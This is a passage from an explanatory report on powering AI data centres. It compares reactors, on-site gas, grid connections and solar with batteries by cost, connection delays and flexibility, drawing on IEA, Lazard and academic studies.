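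Few models of data centres include a reactor. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration* (2026) simulates a small reactor that supplies both the computers and the cooling of a very large data centre. With a constant load, both of the paper's nuclear designs cost more than buying power from the grid. The comparison with gas is less reliable, because the model includes the cost of the reactor's planned shutdowns and the grid power needed during them, but leaves out breakdowns and spare turbines for the gas plant.

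Real gas plants need those spares. The IEA estimates that a data centre with its own gas supply has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for a one-gigawatt load. A campus connected to the grid, as the one in Ohio would be, needs less spare capacity.

### What waiting costs

Newkirk and colleagues report that waits for a grid connection exceed five years in some American regions. According to the IEA, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers such as data centres were stuck in connection queues worldwide in 2026. Building a gas plant on site avoids the connection queue, but manufacturers have quoted waits of four to seven years for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Solar farms with batteries take about two years, including permits.

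To compare a cheap source that arrives late with an expensive one that arrives early, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing lost in the meantime:

speed-adjusted cost = (discounted lifetime cost of power + discounted value of lost computing) ÷ discounted lifetime electricity

They value an hour of one chip at $2.40, the market price for renting an H100, so losing a year of use from 100,000 chips would cost $2.1 billion. The West Texas solar system would cost roughly $170 million to $200 million a year more than electricity from Houston's grid, which they price at $55 per MWh. Avoiding one lost year would therefore cover the extra cost for a decade or more.

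On that measure, solar with batteries ranks first in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15 per cent, including Georgia, where grid power is cheap but takes about three years to get. The result for gas depends on turbine delivery times, on which estimates differ by a year. If gas takes four years, it ranks first almost nowhere. If it takes three, it ranks first in 35 per cent of locations, including the Appalachian region where OpenAI's Ohio campus is planned, and solar's share falls to about 55 per cent.

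The value of $2.40 is even more open to dispute, because it is the full rent, with nothing deducted for buying the chip. A company that expects to wait for power can order its chips later and get better ones. An H100 that cost $30,000 and lasted five years would cost about $0.70 an hour, which leaves $1.70. At a typical location, solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so solar's lead could nearly vanish for a company that times its purchases well. Newkirk and colleagues also estimate grid waits from records of power plants seeking connections, and data centres' waits may be longer or shorter.

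Developers are planning on-site gas plants even though the model's results favour solar. According to IEA slides from June, the pipeline of on-site gas projects for American data centres had reached 47 GW. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building, and the IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. It doubts that on-site generation is always the faster way to power large campuses, since buyers are all ordering from the same few turbine makers.

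Newkirk and colleagues didn't model a reactor, but Lazard assumes one takes seven years to build, five years longer than solar. If this data centre's chips sat idle for those five extra years, it would lose about $10.5 billion before discounting, while its share of a large reactor would cost about $2 billion. The delay would make the reactor a worse choice than solar even if the reactor were free. In practice, the chips would run on the grid or gas until the reactor opened, so a reactor is a plausible second source of power for a data centre but a poor first one.

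### Using less for a few hours

Data centres might also get power sooner from existing plants. American grids have enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. In February 2025, Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that existing plants could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut back at those peaks, giving up 0.25 per cent of the electricity they would use at full power all year. Giving up 1 per cent would raise that to 126 GW. The average cut would last about two hours.

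For comparison, the growth that Smith and colleagues forecast for American data centres between 2024 and 2030 averages 52 GW. The sacrifice also looks small. A quarter of a per cent of the year is about 22 hours, which at $2.40 per chip-hour would cost the 100,000-chip data centre about $5 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for a year in the queue.

The Duke estimate is an upper limit on how much new demand the grid could take, because it compares total demand with total generating capacity and doesn't check whether local lines could carry the power. It also measures capacity rather than clean energy, since much of the extra electricity would come from running existing gas and coal plants for more hours.

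There is some evidence that data centres can reduce their power use when demand is high. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25 per cent for three hours while keeping the most important work on schedule. That August, Google agreed with two utilities to reduce machine-learning work when demand is high. The trial was far smaller than a campus with 100,000 chips, and a company serving millions of users can postpone less of its work than one training a model.

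*Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025) models a data centre that can postpone work and also draw on its backup batteries and on cooling stored in a tank. The model's planning horizon is about a day, which suits the short peaks in the Duke study, but none of these methods would keep a data centre running through a week without wind. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth the sudden swings in power that AI computing causes. It also suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to sites that agree to cut their power use.

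### Where the electricity is expected to come from

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, part of its April 2025 report, estimates which plants physically supply data centres, whatever their owners' contracts say:

| Source | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | About 30 per cent | About 15 per cent | Nearly 70 per cent |
| Gas | 26 per cent | Over 40 per cent | A few per cent |
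| Renewables | 27 per cent | 24 per cent | Nearly 20 per cent |
| Nuclear | 15 per cent | About 20 per cent | Nearly 10 per cent |

In its main case, renewables meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand to 2030, and gas and coal meet over 40 per cent. In the United States, gas adds more than 130 TWh a year by 2030 and renewables 110 TWh. Small modular reactors start supplying power after 2030. By 2035, low-emissions sources supply more than half of the power used by American data centres and nearly 60 per cent of that used by China's.

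This projection is probably too optimistic about US emissions, because the forecast that came with it puts American demand in 2030 a third lower than Smith and colleagues do. In the IEA's case with much faster growth, fossil fuels supply nearly half of the extra electricity worldwide to 2030, because coal and gas plants can run harder while new projects wait for grid connections.

The mix in 2035 also depends on whether small reactors are finished on time. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. The buyers pay only if somebody builds the reactors on acceptable terms. Based on the construction record, the United States might have 0.5 to 3 GW of small and advanced reactors by the end of 2035.

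The agency has nonetheless become more hopeful about nuclear power in general. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that the November *World Energy Outlook* shows global nuclear capacity growing from 420 GW in 2024 to 592 GW in 2035 under stated policies. The IEA names AI and data centres among the reasons, but gives more weight to the war in the Middle East, which has made governments want domestic energy.

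### How much the price of gas matters

Lazard assumes gas costs $3.45 per million British thermal units, while Newkirk and colleagues use $7.70 for their Colorado example. The higher price adds about $28 per MWh to the cost of electricity from an efficient gas plant. Gas prices are also hard to predict at the moment. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the war's effects on gas markets have raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions.

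Construction cost is the other doubtful input. Lazard bases its range on $1,450 to $2,100 per kilowatt, but developers of new gas plants have recently received quotes of $2,400 to $2,600, and the estimate for the Ohio plant is about $3,600.

These inputs greatly change the cost of gas but not its place in the ranking. Power from Lazard's cheapest gas plant costs $51 per MWh, which would rise to about $88 with Ohio's construction cost. Adding the higher fuel price would bring it to about $116, and adding a carbon price of $60 a ton, the highest Lazard tests, would bring it to about $138. New nuclear starts at $175. It would be cheaper than gas only if its developers could borrow at around 4 per cent while the gas plant's developers paid the usual rate, or if the reactor cost much less than Vogtle did.

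### The arguments for and against new reactors

Levelised cost understates the value of firm power from a reactor if a country wants to remove almost all emissions from its grid. In 2018, Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues modelled nearly 1,000 cases with different emissions limits, technology costs and climates. In the zero-emissions cases, having firm low-carbon plants available reduced the cost of electricity by 10 to 62 per cent. Without them, the grid needs many extra panels, turbines and batteries to cover the worst weeks, as the West Texas solar system does.

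The reply is that the advantage is largest when emissions are close to zero, and the grids that serve American data centres are far from that. In the meantime, a few gas plants that run rarely can do the same job. Nuclear power also isn't the only firm low-carbon source. Sepulveda and colleagues included gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide, and Lazard puts geothermal power at $67 to $111 per MWh, though only certain places have suitable rock. An AI company may not need near-perfect reliability. Newkirk and colleagues find that, for training, raising uptime from 90 to 99 per cent is nearly always worth the money, but going beyond 99.9 per cent never is.

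*Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) argues that nuclear plants suit data centres because they run steadily and can be built close by. Nuclear plants also need much less land than solar farms. Matching the Ohio campus's yearly electricity use would take 40 GW of solar panels. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues allow, those panels would cover about 260 square miles, some 60 times the private land described for the campus. Vogtle's four large reactors share about five square miles. But land is so cheap that it hardly affects the cost of solar power in the model, and a data centre on the grid can buy power from panels hundreds of miles away. Solar developers more often struggle to find a willing community than to pay for the land.

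The objection that new reactors cost too much is the easier one to answer. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 0.9 kilowatts, which costs about 20 cents an hour at Lazard's average of $215 per MWh for new nuclear power and 8 cents at its average for gas. The difference is about 5 per cent of the $2.40 hourly rent. An AI company could easily afford that, and Google and Meta are already paying to expand nuclear plants. These figures also count against Altman's 2025 prediction that the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy, since electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Households and steelworks lack the margin to absorb such an increase, so this answer works only if AI companies pay the whole bill themselves.

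The objection that reactors take too long to build is harder to answer. Supporters can say that a data centre needs power for decades, and that a reactor ordered now could take over from gas in the 2030s. That would work if the first supply came from the grid, a short contract or turbines that could move to another site. It works much less well once investors have paid for a large gas plant. The choice is then between a new reactor at $175 or more per MWh and an existing gas plant whose running costs Lazard puts at $32 to $51 per MWh. The owner would need a carbon price, a law or a very determined customer to shut the gas plant down.
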